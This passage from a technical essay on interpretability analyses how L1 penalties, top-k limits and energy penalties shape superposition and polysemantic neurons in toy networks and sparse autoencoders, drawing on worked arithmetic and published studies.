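‖h‖₁ = x₁‖w₁‖₁ + x₂‖w₂‖₁ + … + x_d‖w_d‖₁,

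where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the entries of wᵢ. Each feature adds its own term, which depends on its own direction and not on where the other directions lie. Interference depends on the inner products ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ between different directions, and no such product appears in the penalty.

The penalty depends on how far each direction spreads over the neurons. A direction of length 1 on a single neuron has ‖w‖₁ = 1. If it spreads evenly over s neurons, each entry has size 1/√s, so ‖w‖₁ = √s. The penalty is therefore 41 per cent larger with s = 2 than on a single neuron, and ten times as large with s = 100. The importance that a rare feature needs to be represented rises by the same factor, from 1.5λ to 1.5λ√s. This explains why Elhage and colleagues expect the penalty to most affect features that do not line up with a neuron.

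The four codes on 100 neurons from the previous section show that the L1 penalty has little to do with overlap. All the directions have length 1, and the features are rare.

| Code | L1 size of one direction | Importance needed at full length | Squared overlap per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 1 | 1.5λ | 0 |
| Pair code | 1.4 | 2.1λ | 49 |
| Rotated code | 10 | 15λ | 0 |
| Random directions | about 8 | about 12λ | about 49.5 |

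The rotated code has no superposition, yet the penalty on its features is seven times that on the features of the pair code, which has nearly as much overlap as random directions. The penalty strongly favours the pair code over random directions, but only weakly favours one neuron per feature over the pair code. Giving a feature its own neuron reduces its penalty by only 29 per cent, and the network can do this for at most 100 of the 4,950 features. The rest must either use two neurons each or be dropped. Features are worth keeping on shared neurons if their importance is above 2.1λ, or somewhat less if their directions can shrink.

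In the plain toy model, the penalty can change which neurons fire without changing the overlaps between features. Rotating every feature direction by the same amount doesn't affect the reconstruction, but it can change the L1 penalty. For this reason Elhage and colleagues list an L1 penalty, along with an activation function, as a way to give a layer a privileged basis. Suppose a two-dimensional layer holds four features in the directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each divided by √2. Rotating them by 45 degrees puts them on the two axes and lowers the L1 norm of each from √2 to 1. The penalty falls by 29 per cent, but the features still form two opposite pairs, so the task loss and the amount of superposition stay the same.

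When features occur together, merging them can lower the L1 penalty. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two groups of features, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other. When x₁ and y₁ are both active at strength A, two dedicated neurons have a total activation proportional to 2A. A single neuron whose direction lies halfway between the two features has an activation proportional to √2·A, which is 29 per cent less. The post is about the hidden neurons of a sparse autoencoder, but the same arithmetic applies to any layer with an L1 penalty and weights of fixed size, including the earlier example of ten languages and ten subjects. The post also notes that people expect an L1 penalty to find the true features because of similar reasoning. If features occur one at a time, the penalty is lowest when each has its own neuron.

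### Shrinking activations without changing the code

These calculations assume that the network cannot make its activations smaller for free. The toy model guarantees this by using one matrix for both writing and reading, but an ordinary MLP layer has two separate matrices:

h = ReLU(W₁x),  y = W₂h.

For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Dividing all the weights into a neuron, and its bias if it has one, by 10 and multiplying all the weights out of it by 10 therefore reduces the neuron's activation to a tenth of its size without changing the output y. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons can be rescaled this way in their absolute-value model, which has separate matrices for incoming and outgoing weights, and they rescale the neurons to a common size before plotting them.

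The network can repeat the step, and each repetition cuts the L1 penalty by another 90 per cent while the same neurons fire on the same inputs and the same features overlap. If the weights can grow without limit, the penalised loss can get arbitrarily close to the best loss without a penalty, for any λ. The penalty then affects only the path of training, not which code is best.

Rescaling does not change the task loss, so only the penalty drives it. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the squared length of a neuron's incoming weights, minus that of its outgoing weights, falls at a rate of 2λ times the neuron's average activation. This drift slows as the activation shrinks, and in the meantime the penalty also acts on the features themselves. Jermyn and colleagues used separate matrices, so their network could in principle have escaped the penalty entirely. The strongest penalties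 still hurt its performance, so training evidently did not fully exploit this.

Some common constraints limit a network's ability to lower an L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its outgoing weights to compensate. With tied weights, as in the toy model, making a direction ten times shorter makes the output a hundred times smaller, so the network cannot shrink its activations without damaging the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of each neuron's outgoing weights in their sparse autoencoders, which prevents the compensating increase.

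Weight decay, which penalises large weights, discourages rescaling but does not rule it out. Suppose that a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights both have length 1, that its average activation is H, and that the loss includes γ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalties on the neuron then total 2γ + λH. A tenfold rescaling raises the squared length of the outgoing weights to 100 and changes the total to about 100γ + 0.1λH, which is lower only if λH is more than about 109γ. Smaller rescalings can reduce the total at lower ratios of λH to γ, but no rescaling can bring the weight term below 2γ.

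Adding weight decay also changes which features survive. The term 2γ does not depend on how often the neuron fires, so p no longer cancels. Without any rescaling, a feature on its own neuron needs an importance of more than 1.5λ + 6γ/p. The 6γ/p term is negligible for common features but dominates for rare enough ones, so the combined penalties single out rare features because of the weight decay, not the L1 penalty.

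### What a top-k limit allows

Shrinking all the activations in a layer does not get around a top-k limit, because the limit depends on their order and not on their size. If every activation becomes ten times smaller, the same k neurons still have the largest activations, so the limit keeps the same neurons. Rescaling a single neuron, however, makes its activations larger or smaller relative to those of the other neurons, so it is among the top k more or less often.

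With k = 1, only one neuron can be active on any input. If activations cannot be negative, each feature that the layer represents along a fixed direction must lie on a single axis. This rules out superposition, because two features on different axes are perpendicular, and the toy model's decoder cannot separate two features on the same axis, which point the same way. If activations could be negative, keeping only the entry with the largest absolute value would still allow two features at opposite ends of one axis.

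A limit of k = 2 is much weaker than k = 1. Among 512 neurons there are 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 ways to choose the two that fire, compared with 512 choices for k = 1. A layer in which fewer than half a per cent of the neurons fire can thus have 255 times as many firing patterns as neurons. With k = 3 there are more than 22 million patterns. A network can assign a feature to each pattern if the features are sufficiently rare, as in the pair code.

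The top-k limit also doesn't penalise spreading a feature across neurons until the limit is reached. With k = 20 and a single active feature, that feature can use up to 20 neurons without penalty. Under an L1 penalty, spreading it evenly across 20 neurons would incur √20, or about 4.5, times the penalty of keeping it on one. Once several features are active, they must share the 20 places. A feature that uses ten neurons takes up half of them, so the limit then favours narrow directions more strongly than the L1 penalty does.

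Dedicated neurons can also exceed the top-k limit. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each representing one of 1,000 independent features that are active with p = 0.01, an average of ten features are active per input. With k = 10, more than ten are active on about 42 per cent of inputs, and the layer drops those with the smallest activations. It loses about one active feature in eight. With k = 20, it almost never loses any. The L1 penalty removes a feature from every input if its importance is too low, whereas the top-k limit can drop it only on inputs with more than k active features.

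When a top-k limit is tight, a sparse autoencoder can have lower reconstruction error if each learned feature covers several concepts that often occur together. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) analyse this in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They assume that the true concepts have perpendicular directions and are either on or off, and that the autoencoder's directions are simple sums of concepts. If each learned feature stands for just one concept, the average reconstruction error equals the average number of active concepts minus the average number of active learned features. With averages of ten active concepts and six active learned features, the error is four.

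In one experiment, Mencattini and colleagues gave an autoencoder three learned features, of which two could be active at once. The data had four concepts, each active with probability 0.2. The autoencoder started close to a code with one concept per learned feature. During training, the learned directions moved away from individual concepts and became mixtures of them, and the error fell below what any unmixed code could reach with the same number of active features.

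Their theorems concern an autoencoder that describes activations rather than a network that computes with them, but the basic incentive carries over. If two features always occur together and k = 1, a layer with a separate neuron for each always loses one of them. Using one neuron for the combination would preserve both. Lowering k from 20 to 1 in such a layer would rule out more and more kinds of overlap, but it would also strengthen the incentive to mix features within neurons.

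### Removing a little superposition for free

Elhage and colleagues make a more modest case for L1 penalties in a note on what they call hybrid approaches. They argue that even if removing all superposition would harm performance too much, a network should be able to give up a little of it with essentially no effect, which would make the rest easier to decode. Training has already adjusted the amount of superposition to minimise the loss, and the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so a small change in that amount should barely increase the loss.

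To put this in symbols, let u be the amount of superposition and L(u) the task loss, with its minimum at u₀. For a small change ε,

L(u₀ − ε) ≈ L(u₀) + ½·L″(u₀)·ε².

The increase in task loss grows with the square of the change in overlap. A penalty λR(u) shifts the minimum by roughly λR′(u₀)/L″(u₀), so making λ ten times smaller makes the shift ten times smaller and the increase in task loss a hundred times smaller. This part of the argument is sound for a smooth loss. But the shift reduces superposition only if R′(u₀) is positive, that is, if the penalty rises with the amount of overlap, and the zero slope of the task loss at u₀ doesn't determine whether it does.

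A layer can represent two rare features as opposite directions on one axis. With I = 1 and λ = 0.01, the penalty shortens each direction by about 0.2 per cent. This makes the activations smaller and, as the argument predicts, barely increases the task loss. The two directions remain exactly opposite, so the layer still holds two features in one dimension.

In other cases the penalty pushes towards more overlap. Take two features of equal importance on two perpendicular axes, in the plain toy model, where activations can be negative. This code has no superposition and reconstructs both features perfectly. Now tilt the second direction slightly away from the first, by a small angle φ, so that it becomes approximately (−φ, 1). When only the second feature is active, the first neuron picks up a small negative activation and the penalty rises. When both are active, the second feature reduces the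 first neuron's activation and the penalty falls. If q is the probability that the first feature is active given that the second is, the penalty changes in proportion to

φ·(1 − 2q).

The penalty favours perpendicular directions when q is below 1/2 and the tilt when q is above 1/2. In the second case, even a very weak penalty creates some overlap where there was none, because the task loss grows only with φ². With q = 0.9 and I = 1, the best angle is about λ/3 radians if only the second direction can move. A ReLU on the hidden layer makes overlap more likely, because it removes the small negative activation that had added to the penalty for tilting. The penalty is then reduced by at least a slight negative weight if the two features ever occur together.

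The hybrid argument does hold in other situations. For example, if a layer has no negative activations and the second direction tilts towards the first, becoming (φ, 1), the penalty rises with φ and pushes the two directions apart. So whether a weak penalty reduces superposition depends on the signs of the overlaps and on which features occur together, and in a real network nobody knows either in advance.

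The argument also covers only small steps from one minimum, but a network can have many minima. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks on the same task without any penalty, changing only the learning rate. The networks all reached the same loss, but the number of monosemantic neurons varied widely. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, while at low learning rates many neurons responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues suspect, without much confidence, that no path of equal loss connects these solutions, because otherwise the networks would have kept changing after the loss levelled off. If so, a weak penalty added to a trained network might leave it in a polysemantic minimum, even though a much more monosemantic one exists at the same loss.

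This choice was available largely because the networks Jermyn and colleagues trained had more neurons than features. The researchers also varied the width of the layer and compared networks that started with negative biases, which made them more monosemantic, with networks that did not. The more monosemantic networks had lower loss when there were more than 512 neurons for the 512 features, but slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons.

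## Neurons that stay mixed when superposition is gone

A top-k limit of one rules out superposition in a layer whose activations are never negative, but it does not guarantee one feature per neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes several attempts at Anthropic to train models with sparse activations. In the most extreme attempt, activations were one-hot, so only one neuron in the layer fired at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

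The same group had proposed activation sparsity as a remedy a year earlier. They expected it to raise the loss considerably but thought it would still be worth doing for research, because the resulting models would be easy to analyse. After these attempts they judged the approach "fundamentally non-viable". They do not report the size of the models, their losses or the share of neurons that stayed mixed, so the main support for their judgement is the explanation they give.

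The blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns that many researchers and grantmakers treat superposition and neuron polysemanticity as the same thing. The rotated code has polysemantic neurons without superposition, and rotating its activations back recovers every feature. In a one-hot layer, by contrast, if an on/off neuron fires for both Korean text and HTTP requests, its activation is identical in the two cases, so the layer loses the difference between them and rotation cannot recover it.

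### One neuron for several features

Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Bricken and colleagues use a small example to show why this loss can favour mixed neurons. In it, a layer has a single on/off neuron, and every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature determines a different next token.

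If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty whenever it fires. It is silent on three inputs in four, which leaves three tokens equally likely and a loss of ln 3, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens remain equally likely on every input, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Without any neuron the loss would be ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The polysemantic neuron reduces this by 0.69, the most that any on/off signal can, while the monosemantic neuron reduces it by 0.56.

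The same calculation works for larger layers. A one-hot layer sorts the N features into groups, one for each neuron and one for the silent state, and later layers cannot distinguish features within a group. If the features are equally common and group g contains n_g of them, the lowest possible cross-entropy is

loss = Σ (n_g / N) ln n_g, summed over the groups.

For a fixed number of groups, this sum is smallest when the groups are equal in size. Take 1,000 features and 99 neurons, which together with the silent state make 100 groups. If each neuron responds to one feature, the other 901 features all leave the layer silent, and the loss is 0.901 × ln 901 ≈ 6.13. The model's average uncertainty is then the same as if it were choosing among about 460 equally likely tokens. If every group has ten features, the loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, equivalent to choosing among ten. Ignoring the layer altogether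 would give a loss of 6.91, so the 99 monosemantic neurons reduce it by only about 0.78.

The ten features that share a neuron have parallel directions, but no decoder can recover more than about 10 per cent of any one feature's variance. The layer therefore fails the recovery condition in Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, even though its neurons are polysemantic.

The example still works if each feature only narrows down the next token. If each feature left ten equally likely next tokens, different ones for each feature, both losses would rise by ln 10 and the gap between them would stay the same.

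### Why squared error gives a tie

The toy models of superposition minimise squared error, and under squared error the advantage of mixed neurons disappears. Suppose that the model has to output a list of N numbers, with a 1 for the feature that is present and a 0 for every other feature. If it knows only that the feature belongs to a group of n, its best output is 1/n for each member of the group. The squared error is then

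(1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1)/n² = 1 − 1/n.

An input falls in this group with probability n/N, so the group adds (n − 1)/N to the average loss. Summed over G groups, this gives

loss = (N − G)/N = 1 − G/N.

The loss does not depend on the sizes of the groups. In the four-feature example, both neurons give a loss of 1/2. With 1,000 features and 100 groups, the loss is 0.9 whether each neuron covers one feature or ten.

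Cross-entropy rewards partial information more than squared error does. Narrowing 1,000 candidates to ten cuts cross-entropy from 6.91 to 2.30, but squared error only from 0.999 to 0.9, because an output of 0.1 for the right answer is still far from 1. Splitting any group in two lowers squared error by 1/N, whereas the drop in cross-entropy depends on the split. It is 0.69 for splitting the full set of 1,000 into halves and 0.008 for separating a single feature from the other 999.

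Squared error produces a tie, so even a weak activity penalty can decide the outcome. Suppose each firing has an activation of 1 and adds λ to the loss. The monosemantic code fires on 9.9 per cent of inputs and the evenly mixed code on 99 per cent, so the monosemantic code has the lowest total loss for every λ between 0 and 1. Under cross-entropy, it has the lowest total loss only when λ is between about 6.4 and 7.8. The best code has at least one neuron that covers several features if the penalty is weaker than this, and at least one that never fires if it is stronger. A penalty in that range adds about as much to the loss for a single firing as having no information about the next token would.

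An L1 penalty that works in a toy model may therefore fail in a language model simply because the training loss is different. Bricken and colleagues make the same distinction between losses, and note that sparse autoencoders are safer because they minimise squared error.

### More neurons and unequal features

A wider layer solves the problem, but only once there are almost as many neurons as features. The next table continues the example with 1,000 equally common features.

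| Neurons | Cross-entropy, one feature per neuron | Lowest possible cross-entropy | Squared error in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 6.13 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 499 | 3.11 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 899 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 899 neurons, the best code gives most features a group of their own and pairs up the remaining 200. The monosemantic code leaves 101 features in the silent state, and its loss is more than three times as high. Mixing stops lowering the loss only at 998 neurons, where the monosemantic code leaves two features in the silent state and the best code also has a single pair.

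Allowing a second neuron to fire would also lower the loss without adding any neurons. With 99 neurons and at most two active, there are 4,951 firing patterns (including the one where no neuron fires), more than enough to distinguish all 1,000 features. But the patterns share neurons, so each neuron has to serve about 19 features. Partial information no longer causes the mixing, but this is the pair code again, with the features back in superposition.

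Another objection is that real features are not equally important, so a network might devote its neurons to the few that matter most. This is correct under squared error, where the importance-weighted loss is lowest when the most important features each have their own neuron and the rest share the last one. If A has an importance of 1 and B, C and D each have 0.1, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.05, compared with 0.16 for a neuron that covers A and B. Bricken and colleagues likewise say that squared error can favour the monosemantic solution for some importance curves.

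Language-model training weights every token equally, but a feature can still matter more by being more common. In the four-feature example, a dedicated neuron for A gives the lower cross-entropy if A occurs on more than 40 per cent of inputs, which makes it more than twice as common as each of the others. The effect is weaker with many features. Suppose the 1,000 features follow the pattern that word frequencies roughly follow, where the second most common is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Giving the 99 most common features their own neurons leads to a cross-entropy of 2.03, compared with about 1.0 for the best grouping, in which only about the 20 most common features have a group to themselves. Unequal frequencies would thus produce some clean neurons for very common features and leave most of the layer mixed.

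These figures all assume that exactly one feature is present and that the layer is the model's only source of information. Neither assumption holds in a transformer. The residual stream carries information past each MLP layer, so a later layer may have other information that distinguishes Korean text from an HTTP request. This makes a mixed neuron less harmful than the example suggests. It also means that these formulas can't be used to calculate how mixed the neurons in a real model are.

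### Two features that settle on the same neuron

Neurons can end up mixed even when there are enough for each feature to have its own and sharing has no benefit. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) attribute this to mixing that arises by chance at the start of training and that an L1 penalty then makes permanent.

They used the toy model ReLU(WᵀWx) without a bias, but with at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ d) and an L1 penalty on h. Each training input contained exactly one feature, with the value 1, so h was simply that feature's direction wᵢ. The loss for feature i was

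(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁,

where the sum runs over the other features. The first term rewards a direction of length 1, the second penalises positive interference, and the third is the L1 penalty.

At the start of training, each direction has small random entries on all the neurons. Leaving interference and a constant factor aside, a positive entry wᵢₖ changes at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) wᵢₖ − λ.

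The growth term is proportional to the entry, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every entry. Entries above λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. In a direction with entries 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and λ = 0.1, for example, the squared length is 0.77, so the threshold is about 0.43. The first two entries grow at rates of 0.038 and 0.015, while the third shrinks at a rate of 0.008. As the squared length gets closer to 1, the threshold rises above the second entry, which then shrinks to zero too. After a training time of order 1/λ, only one entry is left, by default the one that was largest initially.

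Two features can easily have their largest initial entry on the same neuron. For any given pair this happens with probability 1/m, and there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs. In about half of these collisions the two entries have the same sign. The features then interfere, both entries come under pressure to shrink, and at least one of the features usually has to settle elsewhere. In the other half the signs are opposite. The inner product is then negative, the output ReLU sets the interference to zero, and nothing pushes the features apart. Lecomte and colleagues therefore expected about

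d²/(4m)

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 with 256 neurons, 16 with 1,024 and 4 with 4,096. They trained models of 256 features across this range of widths and found that the number of polysemantic neurons did fall in proportion to 1/m, with a constant close to 1/4. To bring the expected number down to one would take 16,384 neurons, or 64 for every feature.

Whether these models have superposition depends on the definition. Elhage and colleagues define it as having more features than dimensions, which is not the case here. Prieto and colleagues' definition includes two features at opposite ends of one axis, because their directions overlap and the ReLU decoder recovers both. Either way, the layer had enough dimensions to represent the features separately.

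One reader commented on the post, objecting that the result depends on features never occurring together and predicting that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features did occur together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together.

Co-occurrence probably makes such collisions less likely to form, because opposed features cancel when both are present and the resulting error pushes their directions apart. Once a collision has formed, though, the L1 penalty keeps it in place. Suppose two features sit at opposite ends of one axis, each with length 1, and sometimes occur together. Turning the second direction by a small angle φ towards an unused neuron reduces the error on the joint inputs in proportion to φ², but it raises the penalty in proportion to φ on every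 input that contains the second feature. A small enough turn therefore raises the total loss for any λ above zero.

If λ = 0.1 and the first feature is present in a tenth of the inputs that contain the second, the direction must turn about 24 degrees before the total loss falls below its starting value. Without the penalty, even the smallest turn would reduce the loss. The total loss would be lower with the features on separate neurons, but small training steps cannot get them there.

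The opposite-ends arrangement needs negative activations, which a hidden layer with a ReLU does not have. This may partly explain why Jermyn and colleagues obtained highly monosemantic networks with a well-chosen L1 penalty. For their 512 features and 1,024 neurons, d²/(4m) would be 64 polysemantic neurons, but their hidden layer had a ReLU and several of their features were usually active at once. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that a shared neuron could also be harmless if its two features never occur in the same context, because later layers can use the context to tell them apart. This seems more relevant to the MLP layers of a language model, but the experiments did not test it.

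Other evidence suggests that training does not always use spare neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a small network that learned a task with eight logical clauses using 16 neurons in its first layer. One neuron per clause would have avoided all interference, yet training produced overlapping codes and polysemantic neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* finds that neural noise, like regularisation, can cause incidental polysemanticity, so removing the L1 penalty would not necessarily prevent it.

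Some later work uses "incidental" more broadly. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to interference between features that almost never co-occur, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", and share dimensions to save space. The paper contrasts these with features that share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week. In the experiments with 256 features, there was enough space, and the sharing came only from the starting weights.

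Adding neurons until there are as many as features can remove superposition caused by a shortage of dimensions, but incidental mixing persists until the number of neurons is on the order of the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues therefore propose intervening during training instead. They would duplicate a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies to keep the output the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. They hope each copy would then take over one of the two features, but they did not test this.

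### Neurons that respond to combinations

A layer can also keep all its information in perpendicular directions and still have no neuron for a property that later layers need. Suppose every input shows one of four shapes in one of four colours, and all 16 combinations are equally common. A layer with eight neurons can use one for each shape and one for each colour, so two neurons fire on every input. A layer with 16 neurons can instead use one for each combination, so only one fires.

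The second code has sparser activity. By the earlier arithmetic on merged features, it also needs 29 per cent less total activation if each neuron's outgoing weights have length 1 and the output directions for colour and shape are perpendicular. An L1 penalty therefore favours the combinations, and with a limit of k = 1, they alone can transmit both properties in full.

In the 16-neuron code, no single neuron represents "red". Four neurons fire for red objects, one for each shape. A later layer can still detect red perfectly by adding up those four activations. But red does not have a feature direction in the usual sense, because changing a blue circle to a red circle involves one pair of neurons, and changing a blue square to a red square involves a different pair. Describing the activation vector as a fixed direction for the colour plus a fixed direction for the shape accounts for at most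 40 per cent of its variance.

As in the example of ten languages and ten subjects, the combinations are rarer than the properties they replace. Each colour occurs in a quarter of the inputs and each combination in a sixteenth.

Whether this code is better or worse disentangled depends on what we count as features. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that we cannot call a representation linear without first deciding what the features are. The eight-neuron code is ideal if the features are colours and shapes, because each feature has its own neuron and none overlap. If the features are instead the 16 combinations, the code represents 16 features in eight dimensions, and each neuron responds to four of them. "Red circle" and "red square", for example, overlap because they share the neuron for red.

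*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls a neuron polysemantic if it represents a combination of input features that are independent and do not interact in the process that generates the data. The red-circle neuron is mixed by this standard, because colour and shape are independent here. The classification seems less clear when the combination has its own meaning. If red circles were stop signals and all other objects were irrelevant, a later layer would need exactly this neuron.

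Giving every combination its own neuron takes far more neurons as the number of properties grows. Three properties with four values each need 12 neurons if each value has its own, or 64 if each combination does. Six such properties need 24 or 4,096. The saving in total activation grows much more slowly, from 29 per cent with two properties to 42 per cent with three. Each combination neuron is also trained on fewer examples. If the training data contains no red triangle, the 16-neuron code has no trained neuron for it, but the eight-neuron code can still represent it. A penalty therefore produces combination neurons only if it outweighs both the shortage of neurons and the loss of generalisation.

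The direct evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which have an L1 penalty on the activity of their hidden neurons. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, the LessWrong post behind the arithmetic on merged features, reports that autoencoders trained on synthetic data modelled on coloured shapes learned the combinations instead of the separate colours and shapes. A reader argued in a comment that the intended features were not the natural axes of the data in the first experiments, so the autoencoders were correct to learn other directions. The post's author accepted this for the first dataset, so the results on that dataset are weak evidence for the effect.

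*A is for Absorption* (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with four hidden neurons on four features in perpendicular directions. One feature was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, the incentive disappeared and the autoencoder recovered every feature exactly. When they formed a hierarchy, in which a specific feature occurs only together with a more general one, the autoencoder could fire one neuron instead of two and still reconstruct the input perfectly.

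A penalty can mix features even when they are uncorrelated. The colours and shapes are an example, since knowing the colour does not help predict the shape. Mencattini and colleagues reach the same conclusion for sparse autoencoders in general. In their analysis, mixing depends on how often two concepts are active together and does not require positive correlation.

A neuron for a combination of features lowers the L1 penalty more when those features often occur together. Two independent features that are each active on 5 per cent of inputs occur together on only one input in 400, so adding a third neuron for the combination would reduce their average penalty by just 1.5 per cent. The reduction is 29 per cent for colours and shapes, because every input has one of each. In text, every passage has a language, a genre and a grammatical structure, so neurons for combinations of these could lower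 the penalty substantially, and much more than neurons for combinations of rare, unrelated topics.

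## When an activity penalty does align neurons with features

Under some conditions, an activity penalty does give each feature its own neuron. The clearest proofs are for layers with nonnegative activations under a penalty on squared activations, and they show which properties of the data and the network produce the alignment.

### The price of a shared neuron

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, model a layer as

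h = x₁w₁ + … + x_d w_d + b,

where b is a constant vector. Their features, which they call factors, are properties such as hue or position that nearly always have some value. Each factor varies independently between −a and a, with mean 0 and variance σ². The activations must be zero or positive, like the firing rates of biological neurons, and the layer minimises the average of ‖h‖², the sum of the squared activations, as a measure of energy use.

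Because the factors can be negative, each neuron needs a constant baseline to keep it from going below zero, and a neuron that mixes factors needs a higher one. For example, if a = 1, a neuron that responds to 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ needs a baseline of 1.4, because the expression falls to −1.4 when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. Two separate neurons, one for 0.8x₁ and one for 0.6x₂, need baselines of 0.8 and 0.6. The total variance is the same in both cases, but the squared baseline is 1.96 for the mixed neuron, while the squared baselines of the separate neurons add up to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

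For a whole layer with total variance C, the lowest possible average energy is

(1 + a²/σ²)·C + a² Σ |wᵢₖ||wⱼₖ|,

where wᵢₖ is the entry of factor i's direction on neuron k, and the sum runs over all neurons and all ordered pairs of different factors. If C is fixed, only the sum can change, and it is zero only when no neuron responds to more than one factor. The L1 penalty on nonnegative codes contained no product of two different directions. This one does, so it puts a price on sharing a neuron.

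A single neuron responding to a single factor can supply all the required variance, so fixing the variance does not force the layer to represent every factor. Whittington and colleagues therefore prove another theorem, in which the layer must reconstruct data that mix all the factors. They assume that the mixing directions are perpendicular and equally long, that the layer has at least as many neurons as factors, and that the squared read-out weights have a fixed sum. Under these assumptions, every code with the lowest energy represents all the factors, and no neuron responds to more than one.

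The published version required only that the read-out weights be finite. According to a later correction, no minimum exists in that case, because the network can keep lowering the penalty by shrinking its activities and scaling up the read-out weights to compensate. An ordinary MLP layer can avoid an L1 penalty in the same way.

Whittington and colleagues trained a network with 188 hidden neurons on six independent factors. With nonnegative activations and penalties on squared activations and squared weights, individual neurons specialised in individual factors. Removing any one of these constraints left the neurons mixed. In a deeper network with nonlinearly distorted inputs, only the later layers separated the factors. All these networks had far more neurons than factors.

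Sharing neurons raises the activity penalty much less when features are rare and are zero when absent. If all their directions have nonnegative entries, the neurons need no baseline, and sharing adds to the squared activity only when two features are active together. If two independent features, each active with probability p and then uniform between 0 and 1, share a neuron at full strength, their average squared activity is higher than on separate neurons by a fraction of 0.75p, or 0.075 per cent when p = 0.001. The main reason to separate such features is so that later layers can distinguish them.

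### Which combinations of values occur

Independence is a stronger assumption than the result needs. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that what matters most is whether factors can take their extreme values together. They again study linear codes with nonnegative activations and perfect reconstruction, and they assume more neurons than factors. The layer minimises

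average ‖h‖² + λ(sum of squared incoming weights + sum of squared outgoing weights).

Two small datasets show the difference. In one, the pair (x₁, x₂) takes the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often. In the other, it takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, so each factor reaches its extremes only when the other is zero. The factors are uncorrelated in both datasets. One code gives each factor its own neuron. Another uses two mixed neurons that respond to (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Both codes have the same total squared weights, so only their activity differs.

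| Values that occur | Average squared activity, one factor per neuron | Average squared activity, two mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the first dataset, x₁ + x₂ falls to −2, so the mixed neuron needs a high baseline. In the second dataset, the sum never falls below −1, and the mixed neurons need lower baselines than separate neurons would.

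The exact condition for two factors, after subtracting their means, is that

(min(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂))² + 2v₁v₂·average(x₁x₂) > (v₁ min x₁)² + (v₂ min x₂)²

for all nonzero v₁ and v₂. Each minimum runs over the dataset, and the sign of each factor is chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. If the inequality holds for every mixture, the best code has one factor per neuron. If it fails for any mixture, the best code contains at least some mixed neurons. With v₁ = v₂ = 1, the first dataset gives 4 > 2 and the second gives 1 < 2. The weight penalty λ does not appear in the condition. In one pair of datasets, Dorrell and colleagues changed the best code from separate to mixed by removing a single data point.

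Similar patterns appeared in nonlinear networks. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred, the hidden layer used separate neurons for each. Removing combinations at the corners of the range produced neurons that mixed the two, while removing those along the diagonal did not.

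The condition also applies to features that are either present or absent. Suppose 40 per cent of all texts are in French and 10 per cent are French legal texts. The legal feature never occurs without the French one, so only three of the four combinations occur. Separate neurons for "French" and "French legal text" have an average squared activity of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the first neuron fires only for French texts that are not legal, the average falls to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The inequality fails for the mixture v = (1, −1), so the best linear code at least partly mixes the two features for any value of λ. Sparse autoencoders merge general and specific features in the same way.

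Features that never occur together are easier to align with separate neurons if they are rare. If two such on/off features are equally common, a mixed neuron saves no activity as long as each is present on fewer than a quarter of inputs, and the weight penalty then favours separate neurons. Separating such features depends on each sometimes occurring without the other and on both sometimes being absent.

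A combination must also occur often enough to affect the code. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on the four corner values, with one corner appearing only 1 per cent of the time. When reconstruction errors were penalised heavily, the network represented the factors in separate neurons. When they were penalised less, it accepted errors on the rare corner and mixed the factors.

### How the L1 penalty differs

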